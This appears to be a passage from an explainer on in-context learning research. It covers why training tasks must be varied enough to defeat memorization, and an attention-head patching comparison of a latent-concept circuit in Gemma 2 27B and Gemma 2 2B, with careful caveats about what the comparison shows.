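Training on tasks that span a new one is not always enough. A Markov chain with six symbols has 30 free parameters, and 64 random chains are enough to span them, yet Yan and colleagues found that a model trained on 64 minor tasks still retrieves memorized tasks. Repetition probably explains the difference from Kwon and colleagues' results. They drew new weights for every training prompt, so their models could not succeed by memorizing individual tasks. A model seems to need training tasks that span the new one and are too varied for memorizing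 each to be worthwhile.

### A smaller Gemma

Model size could also affect how well tasks and concepts separate. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* reports a two-step circuit in Gemma 2 27B, found using puzzles with an unstated country. It also tests Gemma 2 2B on such puzzles, where the smaller model's accuracy with 20 demonstrations ranged from 23% (landmark to calling code) to 72% (city to capital).

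Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model, patching attention heads from prompts that match universities with calling codes into prompts that match cities with capitals. Again, a few pairs of heads pushed the answer toward the capital of the university's country. Their effect was much weaker than in the larger model, and their outputs clustered less cleanly by country. The researchers conjecture that larger models have more specialized components for processing concepts.

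The comparison shows that the 2B model also has the circuit, but a weaker version of it. One model of each size is not enough to establish a trend, because models of different sizes also differ in depth, number of heads and often training data. The comparison also doesn't show that the noisy circuit causes the 2B model's low accuracy. The model may not have learned which country some of the universities and landmarks are in, which would weaken both its representation of the country and its answer. Restricting the comparison to places that both models can locate when asked directly would rule out this explanation.
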